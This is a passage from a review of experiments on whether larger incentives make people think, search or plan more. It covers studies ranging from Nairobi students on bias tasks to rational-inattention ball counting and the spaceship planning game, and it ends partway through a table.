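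The evidence against a substantial improvement is strong for the two abstract tasks but not for the two intuitive ones, where gains of 18 and 14 points remain possible. Enke and colleagues say they can't statistically distinguish the results on the intuitive tasks from the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Across all five tasks in the table, the high bonus raised accuracy by 3.7 points, which was not quite significant.

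Beyond the 450 shillings everyone got for showing up, students won an average of 32 shillings in the standard condition and 3,402 in the high-incentive condition. So about 25% of students won the small bonus and about 26% won the one worth a month's income.

Students spent nearly the same time per question, within two seconds, whether they could earn the standard bonus of 130 shillings or nothing. They were about three points less accurate without a bonus, but practice on the unpaid questions may explain that difference. Camerer and Hogarth's count suggested that the first dollar matters more than later ones, but the Nairobi students showed the opposite pattern on time.

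Before publishing, Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with some training in experimental economics to predict the results. They showed them how the unpaid students had done and offered $100 for the best set of predictions. The forecasters expected accuracy to rise by about 25% with the standard bonus and another 25% with the high one. Of their accuracy predictions, 56% fell outside the 95% confidence interval, and nine in ten of those were too high.

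They predicted response times better. They expected the high bonus to add 40 to 60%, close to the actual 39%, though they wrongly expected the standard bonus to add about 25%. They also correctly predicted that the errors wouldn't disappear. Their main mistake was to overestimate how much the extra time would reduce errors.

### What 72 seconds should have achieved

In the cost-benefit model from the first section, multiplying the prize by 100 adds T·ln(100), or about 4.6T, to the best thinking time. If the added time is 72 seconds, T is about 16 seconds. The gap between a person's accuracy and their ceiling is Tc/S, so a hundredfold prize shrinks it to a hundredth of its size. Under this model, a student who was ten points below her ceiling at the standard bonus would be a tenth of a point below it at the high one.

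On this reading, the high bonus eliminated nearly every error that more thinking could prevent. Error rates were still between about 40% and 90%, so nearly all the remaining errors must be ones that people would make however long they thought.

The calculation assumes that only the money matters, but the students spent several minutes per question even without a bonus, so they presumably also cared about being right. Each paid question had an even chance of counting, so the bonus was worth 65 cents or $65 on average. If a right answer was also worth $10 to them in pride, the total stakes rose from $10.65 to $75, about sevenfold. T would then be about 37 seconds, and the gap would shrink to a seventh of its size. That is still a big reduction, so including pride doesn't make it plausible that the students just needed to try harder.

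The model implies an implausibly high cost of thinking. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the high bonus added about 55 seconds to the time students spent and ten points to their scores. If only the money matters, T is 12 seconds, and students with 65 cents at stake stopped when they were still ten points below their ceiling. Stopping there makes sense only if a second of thinking costs them about half a cent, or $19 an hour. At that rate, a student would earn the median monthly income in a little over six hours.

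Enke and colleagues suggest that students may have spent only modestly more time because they find thinking very unpleasant, are overconfident, or believe that more thinking wouldn't help. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Overconfidence is probably a large part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 7, students' average confidence in their answers was 6.2 for both the Cognitive Reflection Test and the card tasks. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to keep thinking, whatever the prize. The model misses this because it assumes that people know how likely they are to be wrong. Students' confidence also barely changed with the size of the bonus, which counts against another explanation, that a huge bonus makes people suspect the question is too hard for them and give up.

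### Looking at the problem the right way

Enke and colleagues think students lacked the right way of looking at the problem. The two card tasks are good evidence for this. With the standard bonus, 19% of students solved the abstract version with colors, while 59% solved the more familiar version set in a bar and spent about 70 seconds less on it. Offering 13,000 shillings did not raise the share who solved the abstract version.

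The kinds of mistakes students made also fit this explanation. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the high bonus made students less likely to give the tempting wrong answer. In the abstract base-rate questions, fewer students ignored the base rate completely with the high bonus than with the standard one, but answers were no closer to the right one on average. Students may have noticed that the base rate mattered without knowing how to use it.

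The questions also differ in whether a student can check an answer without knowing the correct method. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120, so anyone who adds up the prices will see that the answer is wrong. Enke and colleagues similarly point out that the tempting answers in this test are relatively easy to disprove. A student who answers 80% to the cancer question can think about it for five minutes without seeing a contradiction, unless she starts counting the healthy women who test positive.

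In Nairobi, neither grades nor intelligence test scores robustly predicted which students would improve with the high bonus, whereas Camerer and Hogarth's framework suggests that more skilled students would gain more. A defender of the framework could say that grades and test scores measure the wrong skills, since a clever student who has never learned to combine probabilities may be no better prepared than anyone else.

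The students do not seem to have been unusually weak at such problems. Without pay, they got 34% of the Cognitive Reflection Test questions right, compared with 36% for the same two questions in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' collection of mostly American and European studies. Students at the most selective American universities do better, so their ceiling is probably higher.

### The dispute over anchoring

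Enke and colleagues also use their results to argue against resource-rational explanations of bias. They single out a 2018 model in which anchoring comes from a sensible use of limited time. They say the model predicts less anchoring when accuracy pays more, and that they directly tested this mechanism and rejected it.

In the model, a person starts at the anchor and considers small changes to the estimate, one at a time. The person is more likely to accept a change if it makes the estimate seem more plausible. With enough steps, the anchor would stop mattering, but each step takes time, so a sensible person stops early, with an estimate that is still too close to the anchor. The person should take more steps when errors carry a larger penalty and fewer when time is more valuable.

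Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested these predictions with a game about buses. Participants recruited online saw a timetable, ten examples of actual departure times, and the time a passenger reached the stop. They then predicted when the passenger would get on a bus. Depending on the round, they faced a penalty of 10 points per unit of error, a penalty of 30 points per second taken, both, or neither.

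The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions and gave them no anchor. Lieder and colleagues inferred one from the pattern of errors, a delay of about 7.5 minutes. When taking time was not penalized, people moved 43.6% of the way from the anchor to the actual departure time without a penalty for errors, and 57.8% with one. When both time and errors were penalized, they moved 42.5% of the way.

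The second experiment had 43 participants after exclusions. Before each prediction, they had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. When time was free, the penalty for errors raised their adjustment from 30.0% to 44.4%, and paying for time as well lowered it to 32.0%. (The text of the paper gives a much smaller average effect of the penalty, from 31.2% to 34.2%, which doesn't match the figures in its own table.)

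These percentages probably exaggerate the bias. The actual departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would predict less extreme delays than many that occurred, and would seem by this measure to have adjusted too little. The differences between conditions are more informative, as is the finding that a later anchor raised the average prediction from about 10 to 12 minutes.

People in the bus game responded to tiny sums (a perfect prediction in the first experiment earned one cent), while the students in Nairobi didn't respond to 13,000 shillings. One reason may be that the bus game compared a penalty for errors with no penalty, whereas the random comparison in Nairobi was between two bonuses. Another possible reason is that the bus players had seen ten examples and could use them to improve on the anchor, while few students in Nairobi probably had much idea how long light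 takes to reach Jupiter.

That second distinction is part of the model. When someone has only a vague idea of the answer, a step in the wrong direction seems almost as plausible as one in the right direction, so extra steps achieve very little. In a simulation of an older experiment in which the experimenters supplied the anchors, the model predicted an adjustment of 44.5% without pay and 44.1% with it. Without a measure of how uncertain the students were, a result like the one in Nairobi therefore doesn't contradict the model.

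Enke and colleagues go too far in rejecting the model, but their result still casts some doubt on the wider claim that people weigh effort sensibly. It is hard to see why students would spend only 24 more seconds on the anchoring question for a prize a hundred times larger, unless they thought further effort was pointless, and they may have been right. A fairer test of the model would offer a month's income for predicting buses.

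### What the seconds include

All of these arguments rely on response time as a measure of thinking, but it includes everything a student does before submitting an answer. The students with the high bonus spent over nine minutes on each intuitive base-rate question, including reading time. They probably spent some of that time calculating, but they may also have been rereading the question, checking an answer they had already settled on, worrying about losing 13,000 shillings, or thinking about how to spend the money.

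The correlation between time and accuracy may be misleading here too. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point increase in accuracy. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the high bonus increased the time spent by less than a minute but raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

People also take longer over some choices for reasons that have little to do with stakes. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) had people make 27 choices between payments available on different dates. They reasoned that if first impressions of value are rough and improve with thought, a sensible person will spend less time when one option is much better. Their model explained 54% of the variation in average decision time.

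People slow down for close choices, but experimenters have found that they slow down too much, spending too long on near-ties and too little time on choices with more to gain. If two kettles are almost equally good, it is hard to tell which is better, but choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Someone with several things to buy should spend less time on the kettles and more on a choice where a mistake would matter. People used their time better when the experimenters cut them off for taking too long.

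## How much information people gather before they choose

Some experimenters avoid the problems with response times by counting the pieces of information people gather before they choose, such as the price quotes they ask for or the practice draws they take from a gamble.

### When to stop shopping

Suppose a woman is phoning shops to buy a washing machine. She knows that prices range evenly from $400 to $500, and each call costs her $2 in time. If her best quote so far is x dollars above $400, the next shop will beat it with probability x/100, and when it does, she will save x/2 dollars on average. The expected saving from one more call is therefore x²/200 dollars. She should keep calling while that is more than $2, so she should stop at the first price of $420 or less. Economists call $420 her reservation price. On average, she will need five calls to find a price that low.

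Suppose a shopper calls sellers one at a time, each call costs c dollars, and prices are spread evenly over a range of W dollars. She should accept the first price within √(2Wc) dollars of the lowest possible price, which takes √(W/(2c)) calls on average. If she is buying a car for between $4,000 and $5,000 and each call costs $2, she should hold out for a price of about $4,063 or less, which takes about 16 calls on average. That is about three times the five calls she should expect to make if prices ranged over only $100, a tenth as much. But if each call also costs ten times as much, or $20, the average falls back to five.

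Experimenters usually deduct the cost of each offer from the participant's winnings. Paying real money instead of points therefore raises both the value of a good offer and the cost of seeing another one, so the best point to stop searching barely changes. Real money could still help people find that point, but there is no reason to expect it to make them search more.

In a 1982 experiment by the economist John Hey, participants searched for the lowest price without complete information about the range of prices on offer. In a 1987 experiment, he proposed several stopping rules to classify what people did (Neugebauer, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2014, *Recall Searching with and without Recall*), such as stopping as soon as a quote is worse than the one before. According to Camerer and Hogarth, paying people in these two experiments had no significant effect on how often they stopped at the best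 moment or on the rules they seemed to follow.

One reason may be that stopping in slightly the wrong place costs very little. If the woman buying a washing machine accepts anything up to $430, she pays $5 more for the machine on average but saves $3.33 on calls, so she is $1.67 worse off. Even when the stakes are large, she has little reason to work out the exact rule.

Later experiments often found that people stop searching too early, compared with someone who cares only about average winnings. Kogut (1990) found this even after allowing for risk aversion, which could discourage people from continuing because another search costs money for certain and may bring nothing. Sonnemans (1998) also concluded that risk aversion couldn't explain the shortfall. Practice seems to help, since people in the experiments by Neugebauer and colleagues moved toward the best reservation rule as they gained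 experience, whether or not they could go back to an earlier offer.

### Free samples

In other experiments, information is free. The participant sees two decks of cards on a screen and doesn't know what is in them. She can draw from either deck as often as she wants without winning or losing money. When she feels ready, she chooses a deck, and the computer makes one final draw from it for real money.

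The decks often contain rare outcomes. For example, one deck always gives 3 points, while the other gives 32 points 10% of the time and otherwise nothing. The risky deck averages slightly more (3.2 points), but someone who draws from it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing the 32.

Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, gave students in Basel six pairs of decks. In the first study, 44 students earned about 4 cents per point and took a median of 11 draws per pair. In about one case in seven, they drew nothing from at least one deck. The researchers blamed this on the "meager financial incentives" and left those cases out of the analysis. In the second study, 39 students earned ten times as much per point and took a median of 33 draws. They missed the rare outcome in 25% of cases, compared with 50% in the first study.

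It is hard to say how much of this increase was due to the money, because the two levels of pay came from separate studies and students weren't randomly assigned to them. After each pair of decks, the students in the second study also had to report which outcomes they had seen and estimate how often each had come up. Students who expected these questions had a reason to draw more cards, whatever the pay.

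The extra draws seem to have improved people's choices a little. On average across the six pairs in Hau and colleagues' tables, students chose the deck with the higher average payoff 36% of the time in the first study and 44% in the second. In a third study, with the same high pay, students had to draw 100 cards, and they chose that deck 51% of the time. Students who had drawn few cards did worse than the 50% expected from random choice, probably because a deck whose value depends on a rare prize looks bad to anyone who hasn't seen the prize.

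Choosing the better deck was worth very little, however. The two averages never differed by more than 0.2 points, or about 8 cents at the higher rate. That makes 33 draws look like a lot, but until they had drawn from the decks, the students couldn't rule out that one was far better.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled 55 datasets from experiments where people could draw as many samples from the options as they liked before choosing. Across more than 40,000 choices, the median number of draws was 20, and in 36% of cases people missed at least one possible outcome. People did not draw significantly more or fewer samples when their pay depended on their choices.

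That result doesn't contradict Hau and colleagues, because it concerns whether people were paid, not how much, and studies with and without pay may differ in other ways. But it doesn't support them either, and theirs is the only comparison of different stakes in Wulff and colleagues' list of known influences on the number of draws.

Competition and the number of options had large effects on search in some of the other experiments on that list. In one, people typically took 34 draws when they had 32 options and 5 when they had two. In another, people typically drew only once when competing with someone else, compared with 18 times when not. Across the pooled data, people took one or two more draws when they could lose points and about two fewer in the second half of an experiment.

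Small samples may also make people think they have seen enough. By chance, the decks tend to look more different in a few draws than they really are. Wulff and colleagues found that the two averages people had experienced typically differed by about 40%, compared with about 19% in experiments that told people the true odds. Someone who takes only a few draws often sees a clear winner, which is a good reason to stop. Higher stakes may not help much, because she doesn't know her sample exaggerates the difference.

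### Looking harder at red and blue balls

People also search by looking more carefully at what is already in front of them. This is harder to measure, so economists infer it from how often people are right. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed 52 students screens with 100 red and blue balls. Either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability, and the students had to say which. There was no time limit, so anyone could get every answer right by counting, but very few did. The students had to stay until everyone had finished, so they couldn't leave earlier by rushing.

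Students earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a right answer, and each point gave them a 1% chance of winning $40. Each student answered 50 questions at each of the four rewards, but only one of the 200 questions counted, so a right answer was worth an average of 1 cent at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%.

These experiments test the theory of rational inattention, which applies the cost-benefit model to paying attention. In its general form, the theory requires only that people in this task make sensible use of whatever they have noticed and don't become less accurate when the reward rises. Among the students, 81% showed no significant violation of either requirement. This supports the theory, but Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the test isn't demanding.

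Economists often make more specific assumptions about how much effort attention takes. The data are clearly inconsistent with one of these, that attention takes no effort up to a fixed capacity that nobody can exceed. If that were true, people would be as accurate for 5 points as for 95.

Another popular assumption uses Claude Shannon's measure of information, the bit. With two equally likely answers, someone who is right half the time has gained 0 bits, and someone who is always right has gained 1 bit. If every bit costs the same, the best accuracy p for a reward of R is given by

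ln(p/(1 − p)) = R/κ

where κ depends on how costly information is. One measurement is enough to calculate κ, and the formula then predicts accuracy at every other reward. If people are right 71% of the time for 40 points, they should be right 89% of the time for 95 points. The students managed only 75%.

Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individual students. This matters because some students guessed at every reward while others were nearly always right, so the average could be misleading. In 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same student, accuracy improved significantly less than the formula predicts in 66 and significantly more in only 8. An earlier experiment by Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, also found that people respond to incentives less than this model implies.

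Like the students in Nairobi, these students may have wanted to be right for its own sake. If being right was worth an extra 158 points to them at every reward, the formula gives accuracies of 67%, 70%, 73% and 75%, almost exactly what they achieved. Those points would be worth about 32 cents per question, which isn't absurd. The total stakes would then have risen by only about half, even though the money rose nineteenfold. The 158-point figure was chosen after the fact to fit the results, but it shows that a weak response to money doesn't by itself prove that the assumed cost of information is wrong.

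Pride can't explain another failure of the formula. Dean and Neligh asked 23 students to choose between two answers, one of which paid off when a screen showed more than 50 red balls and the other when it showed 50 or fewer. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for every ball further from 50. If only Shannon's measure mattered, people would make as many mistakes with 51 red balls as with 60, because the payoffs are the same. The cost functions that fit best make similar screens harder to tell apart and allow for a weaker response to rewards.

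Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments shows that people look harder when information becomes more useful. In it, 28 students could take a safe 50 points or choose option B, which paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls on the screen and less if there were 49. Most didn't find out which it was. When there were 51 red balls, they chose B only 28% of the time. The researchers then added option C, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. With 51 red balls, C was the worst choice, but adding it raised the share choosing B to 56%. This is probably because C gave people a reason to look at the screen, and those who looked discovered that B was best.

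More reward doesn't improve every kind of perception. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed this and other experiments to test whether attention stays fixed whatever the reward. They rejected fixed attention for the red and blue balls, for counting balls, and for judging which shape appeared most often, but couldn't reject it for judging angles or checking equations. In the ball-counting task, accuracy at the reward level where people did worst was about two-thirds of accuracy at the level where they did best, compared with 96% for angles.

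Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may reach the limit of what they can see in an angle even when little money is at stake, and that looking longer doesn't help. With the equations, they say, people already got over 80% right at the low reward, which left less room for improvement, and there were only two reward levels to compare. So the equations are weaker evidence for fixed attention than the angles.

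### Paying people to say yes

The people looking at red and blue balls earned more for being right, so they had no reason to hope for one answer over the other. But people who are paid to accept something get the money whether or not accepting was wise. The economist Sandro Ambuehl has studied whether offering people more money to take part in something unpleasant leads them to look for reasons to accept.

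They can do this without deceiving themselves. Suppose a medical trial is equally likely to be harmless or to make a volunteer ill, and she would pay $200 to avoid the illness. If the trial pays $50, she loses $50 by refusing a harmless trial and $150 by accepting a harmful one. If it pays $150, the two losses are reversed.

She has time to phone only one of two doctors. The cautious doctor rejects every harmful trial and half of the harmless ones. The relaxed doctor approves every harmless trial and half of the harmful ones.

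When the trial pays $50, she should phone the cautious doctor and accept only if he approves. The relaxed doctor wouldn't help, because even with his approval there is still a one in three chance of illness, which is too high for $50. When the trial pays $150, she should phone the relaxed doctor. The cautious doctor wouldn't help, because even if he rejects the trial there is a one in three chance that it is harmless, and $150 makes the risk worth taking.

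The right decision is worth $12.50 to her on average in both cases. She searches as much as before, but switches from a doctor who approves a quarter of trials to one who approves three-quarters. If the trial is harmful, her chance of accepting it rises from zero to a half.

In *Who Opts In*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) derived predictions from the standard rational inattention model and tested them in an experiment with real incentives. Larger payments changed both what information people gathered about a deal and who accepted it. Both effects made people more likely to end up with a worse outcome than they had expected. They may still have been right to accept, since a larger payment can make a bigger risk worthwhile.

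Search can become both longer and more one-sided. If the woman had time to call several doctors who sometimes make mistakes, she might accept as soon as one approves but ask for a second opinion whenever one objects. An experimenter who counted her calls would record more search, but she would have made every extra call hoping to overturn an objection.

Hau and colleagues' deck experiment showed no sign of this. The students divided their draws about equally between the two decks at both levels of pay. They had no reason to favor either deck in advance, and no one offered them a bonus for choosing a particular one.

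### How large the responses are

| Experiment | Change in incentives | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Price and wage search (Hey 1982, 1987) | From no pay to pay | No significant change in optimal stopping or apparent search rules |
| Free samples (Hau and colleagues) | 10 times as much per point | Median draws rose from 11 to 33 |
| Red and blue balls (Dean and Neligh) | 19 times as much per right answer | Accuracy rose from 67% to 75% |
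| Deals with uncertain results (Ambuehl and colleagues) | Larger payment for accepting | Different information gathered, more disappointment |

Accuracy understates how much more information the students gathered about the red and blue balls when they were paid more, so their response is closer to that of the students with the decks than it looks. If we treat the students as one person, 67% accuracy corresponds to 0.085 bits of information per question and 75% to 0.19 bits. They gained slightly more than twice as much information for 19 times the money, while the students with the decks took three times as many draws for ten times the money.

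A difference in effort is one plausible reason for the remaining gap. Another draw takes a keystroke and a second or two, whereas people have to count the balls to reliably tell 49 red ones from 51. The request to estimate frequencies may also explain part of the gap. Dean and Neligh's estimate is the more trustworthy one because the same people answered the same kind of question at every reward.

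Hey's results are the hardest to compare with the others because every offer costs money, so searching longer isn't necessarily better. Stopping too early and stopping too late both count as mistakes, so pay could change how long people search without changing how often they stop at the best moment. In Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment, a larger payment can change people's decisions by changing which facts they look for, so the amount of search isn't the main concern there either.

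## How many steps ahead people plan

Besides gathering facts, people making a decision have to work out what each option will lead to. Psychologists often use a computer game about spaceships to test whether higher stakes make people do this. The game separates people who work out where each option leads from people who repeat whatever was rewarded before, but it doesn't measure how many steps ahead someone thinks.

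Working out where each option leads is called model-based control, because it requires a mental model of what each action does. Repeating what worked before, much like a habit, is called model-free control. Suppose three of a man's usual routes to work cross the same bridge, and the bridge closes. If he drives by habit, he has to get stuck once on each route before he avoids all three. With a map in his head, he only has to get stuck once, but using the map takes more effort.

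### One trial by hand

*Metacontrol of decision-making strategies in human aging* (Bolenz, Kool and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the game in which each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet, where the player collects between 0 and 9 pieces of treasure. The amount on each planet drifts up and down during the session, so the player has to keep track of both.

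In this example, the blue and green ships are one pair, and the orange and yellow ships are the other. Blue and orange fly to the red planet, and green and yellow fly to the purple planet. A player expects 4 pieces on the red planet and 5 on the purple one. Her habits match these expectations, so she values blue and orange at 4 and green and yellow at 5. The computer offers her blue and green, and she tries blue anyway and finds 8 pieces. If she moves her expectation halfway toward what she found, she now values both the red planet and the blue ship at 6.

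On the next trial, the computer offers her orange and yellow.

| Ship | Destination | Value from planning | Value from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Red planet | 6 | 4 |
| Yellow | Purple planet | 5 | 5 |

Planning favors the orange ship, because it flies to the planet where she just found a lot of treasure. Habit favors the yellow ship, because she hasn't flown the orange one since then and still values it at 4. If the computer had offered blue and green again, both methods would have favored blue. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart only when the pair of ships changes.

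Most players seem to use a mixture of the two. Researchers describe the mixture with a weight, w, which runs from 0 (all habit) to 1 (all planning):

value of a ship = w × value from planning + (1 − w) × value from habit

For the orange ship this gives 6w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 2w. The yellow ship is worth 5 either way, so the player prefers orange if her w is above 0.5. Real players are inconsistent, so the researchers assume only that a player is more likely to choose the ship with the higher value. They then find the w that best fits a few hundred of the player's choices.

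In the original version of this game, the two-step task, the first choice usually led to a particular place, but not always. There the player made a second choice and won either one point or nothing. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that players of this version had no incentive to plan. Multiplying the points by five would not have created one, because planning did not earn players more points. In the spaceship version, players who plan more earn more, so higher stakes give them a reason to plan.

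### Points that count five times

Kool, Gershman and Cushman introduced the stakes version in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). Before each trial, a cue tells the player whether the treasure will count once or five times. People planned more when planning was more accurate than habit, and also when the rewards were larger. Because each player faces both levels of stakes in random order, neither practice nor differences between people can easily explain the result.

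Bolenz and colleagues repeated this with 62 adults aged 18 to 30 and 62 aged 57 to 80. Each played 320 trials, half of them at high stakes, where points counted five times. On average, w was 0.05 higher in the high-stakes trials. The estimates imply that it rose by about 0.11 among the younger adults and did not rise among the older ones.

The first study in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues, 2022) had 126 participants, but it is only partly new evidence because they included some of the same younger adults. The second study was an independent repetition with 205 new participants, who again relied more on planning at high stakes. The researchers calculated that the data were about 23 million times more likely if w differed between the two stakes levels than if it didn't.

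The players also did better at high stakes, collecting 0.31 more pieces of treasure per trial than the average available, compared with 0.18 more at low stakes. If each planet were equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 9, someone who always knew which planet was better would collect 1.65 more than the average. Higher stakes therefore raised players' gain from about a tenth of that maximum to nearly a fifth. No player could reach the maximum, because the amounts keep changing.

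The title of the 2022 paper refers to "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much people enjoy thinking. The researchers expected people high in this trait to respond less to the stakes, since they would think hard anyway. An earlier experiment on switching between tasks had found this pattern. But people who enjoyed thinking responded to the stakes about as much as people who didn't, with a correlation of only 0.06 in the second study. Camerer and Hogarth suspected that money often has little effect because volunteers already enjoy thinking, and these results don't support that explanation for this game. The participants were students who mostly scored above the middle of the scale, so the results may not apply to people who really dislike thinking.

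The sums were tiny. In the 2019 experiment, Bolenz and colleagues paid 10 euro cents for every 60 points. Choosing a planet with 3 more pieces than the other earned an extra half a cent at low stakes and an extra 2.5 cents at high stakes.

Two cents changed how people decided in the spaceship game, while a month's income barely improved the answers of the students in Nairobi. Players of the spaceship game already know how to plan. They only have to remember where four ships go, and the extra money has to motivate them to use what they know. Many of the students seem not to have known the right method.

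### When planning gets harder

The 2019 experiment also varied how much effort planning took. In half of the blocks, one pair of ships swapped destinations every 6 to 14 trials, so players had to keep relearning where the ships went. Among younger adults, w was roughly 0.08 lower in these blocks. In the first study of the 2022 paper, higher stakes also helped less when the ships kept swapping. Players' advantage over the average available reward rose from 0.32 to 0.62 pieces when destinations were fixed, but only from 0.25 to 0.41 when they swapped.

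This fits the cost-benefit account, but a harder problem can also make planning more useful. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, people tended to plan more as a task became more complex, but went back to habit when the complex task was also very uncertain. Raising the stakes in a difficult task might therefore have little effect if people don't trust their understanding of the situation.

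### Where the higher stakes made no difference

The older adults in the 2019 experiment planned less than the younger ones overall, so they may have found the game too hard. To check this, Bolenz and colleagues compared 26 people from each group who had earned similar amounts. The younger adults still responded more to the stakes. In a separate test of mental control, the older adults did better for larger rewards, so they weren't indifferent to rewards in general.

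Older adults may not have responded to the stakes because the stakes changed too quickly. The cue was random on every trial, and players had three seconds to choose a ship. Bolenz and colleagues point to another experiment in which incentives stayed the same for longer blocks and did improve older adults' performance, though less than younger adults'. They also suggest that older adults may have tried to get every choice right, whatever it was worth. If so, their lack of response to the stakes wouldn't mean they were bad at judging when to think.

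As a group, children didn't respond to higher stakes either. In *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, Smid, Ganesan and colleagues (2023) gave the game to 69 children aged 6 to 13 from schools around London. To make the stakes obvious, the treasure turned from blue to gold when it was worth five times as much. After a practice phase, 96% of the children could say where each ship went. Older children planned more than younger ones, but w was not significantly higher at high stakes (p = 0.255), and the response to stakes didn't grow with age. Smid and colleagues had found the same in an earlier sample of children.

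With 69 children, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, nearly all of these children knew the map, so higher stakes don't always make people use the relevant knowledge they have.

The children who did respond to the stakes tended to do worse on the hard items of a separate attention test. Smid and colleagues suggest that these children were good at avoiding effort. This points to a general problem with the design, which has only low-stakes and high-stakes trials. A difference between them could mean that players planned more than usual at high stakes or less than usual at low stakes. The experiment with digits and nouns had the same problem.

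Some of the failures involved young adults, so age can't be the whole explanation. Tashjian, Wise and Mobbs (2022), in *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection*, ran three studies with 200 people each, nearly all in their twenties and thirties. They replaced the spaceships with a forest of gnomes, elves, fairies and dragons, but kept the structure of the game and the fivefold stakes. Each participant played two versions:

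- in all three studies, one version was about protection, and players collected shields that reduced the damage from dragon fire;
- the other version was about collecting sacks for carrying coins (study 1), collecting the coins themselves (study 2) or avoiding flames (study 3).

Higher stakes clearly increased planning in only one of these six games, the one in which players collected coins directly. It is also the one most like the spaceship game. Even in that game, players didn't collect more at high stakes after the researchers adjusted for how much was available.

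Tashjian and colleagues first suspected that study 1, with only 100 trials per game, was too short. In an unplanned analysis, they found a hint that the stakes began to matter toward the end (p = 0.036). They doubled the length in studies 2 and 3, but the stakes still had no clear effect on planning for protection or for avoiding flames.

In the protection games, players may have had little room to plan more, since their average w was already between 0.72 and 0.76. That can't explain the result for flames, where w averaged 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 for coins. Players in the study with flames did take longer to choose at high stakes, so they seem to have noticed the cue, but as measured by w, they didn't use the extra time to plan more.

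What the points represented affected planning more than how many were at stake. In studies 2 and 3, w was about 0.2 higher for shields than for coins or flames. In study 1, it was about 0.3 higher for shields than for sacks. (The paper gives an average of 0.14 for sacks, but this is probably a misprint for about 0.42, which fits its other figures.) All of these games paid out the same way, through a bonus at the end.

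### What w can't show

The game tests only one step of foresight. To choose well, the player has to remember that the orange ship goes to the red planet and how much treasure was there. Players in Tashjian and colleagues' studies typically chose in less than a second. Thinking through a career change or a chess endgame is a different activity, so a higher w on such short decisions is weak evidence that people would look further ahead in either.

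Choices that look exactly like planning may not even require foresight. A player could learn to treat the blue and orange ships as the same ship, so after a good trip on blue she would choose orange without thinking about planets. *Hierarchical Action Control* raises the broader concern that it can be hard to tell what people learn in tasks with several stages, and that what they learn may not match the assumptions behind the analysis.

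Also, w measures planning only relative to habit, so it might not change if a larger reward made a player rely more on both. Bolenz and colleagues found that w fell at high stakes for some people, especially older ones, and suggest that these people may have responded to the larger rewards by relying more on habit. The improvement in players' scores helps here because measuring it doesn't require separating planning from habit.

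### Measuring depth in steps

Other games are designed to measure planning depth itself. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* (Steffen, Marković and colleagues, 2023), players fly among six planets, gaining or losing fuel at each. They have two or three moves per round, and on each move they either go to the next planet clockwise or jump to a particular planet further away.

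Suppose the next planet clockwise takes away 10 units of fuel, the one after it gives 20, and a jump leads to planets that give nothing. A player who looks one step ahead will jump to avoid losing 10, while one who looks two steps ahead will go clockwise and gain 10 overall, not counting the small amount of fuel used for travel. The researchers can estimate how far ahead a player looks by comparing the player's first moves over many rounds with the moves that looking one step, two steps or further ahead would produce.

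Estimated planning depth averaged 2.1 steps for 25 younger adults and 1.8 for 27 older ones. People who took longer tended to plan further ahead (correlation of 0.51). When players had three moves instead of two, their estimated depth rose by 0.69 steps.

Steffen and colleagues note that most players planned at least two steps ahead in rounds with three moves, but fewer than two in the easier rounds with two moves. They infer that players could have planned further in the easier rounds but didn't make the effort. If so, higher stakes might get them to plan further in those rounds.

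But the comparison is weaker than it looks. In a round with two moves, the estimate can't go above 2, so any uncertainty about a player pulls the average below 2. The method also starts by treating every possible depth as equally likely, so before it uses any data, its estimate is 1.5 steps for rounds with two moves and 2 steps for rounds with three. Some of the increase of 0.69 steps may come from this initial difference.

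Everyone in this experiment could earn the same bonus of up to 10 euros, so it doesn't test the effect of higher stakes. But it shows that researchers can estimate how many steps ahead people plan, which a good test would need to do.

### Paying for each look ahead

The Mouselab-MDP, which Consul and colleagues used to make planning visible, comes closer to such a test. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) used it to vary both the benefit and the cost of planning. Players guide a spider through a maze and can pay for clicks that reveal hidden gains and losses. Their score is the sum of the gains and losses on their path, minus the price of their clicks.

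The researchers randomly assigned 208 people in the United States to one of four conditions. In two of them, each location held −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6 points, with equal probability. In the other two, each location held −1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 points. Each click cost 1 point in one condition of each pair and 5 points in the other. Everyone played 35 rounds and earned a bonus of 0.2 cents per point, up to $5.

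To estimate roughly what a click was worth, suppose a player has two equally promising routes and looks at one location on the first. In the small range, half of the locations hold a gain, which averages 4 points. She takes the first route if she sees a gain and the other if she sees a loss. The click improves her score by 2 points on average, before subtracting the points charged for it. The same calculation for the large range gives 160 points, mostly because a click can save her from losing 1,000.

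| Rewards | Price of a click | Average value of the first click | Average number of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
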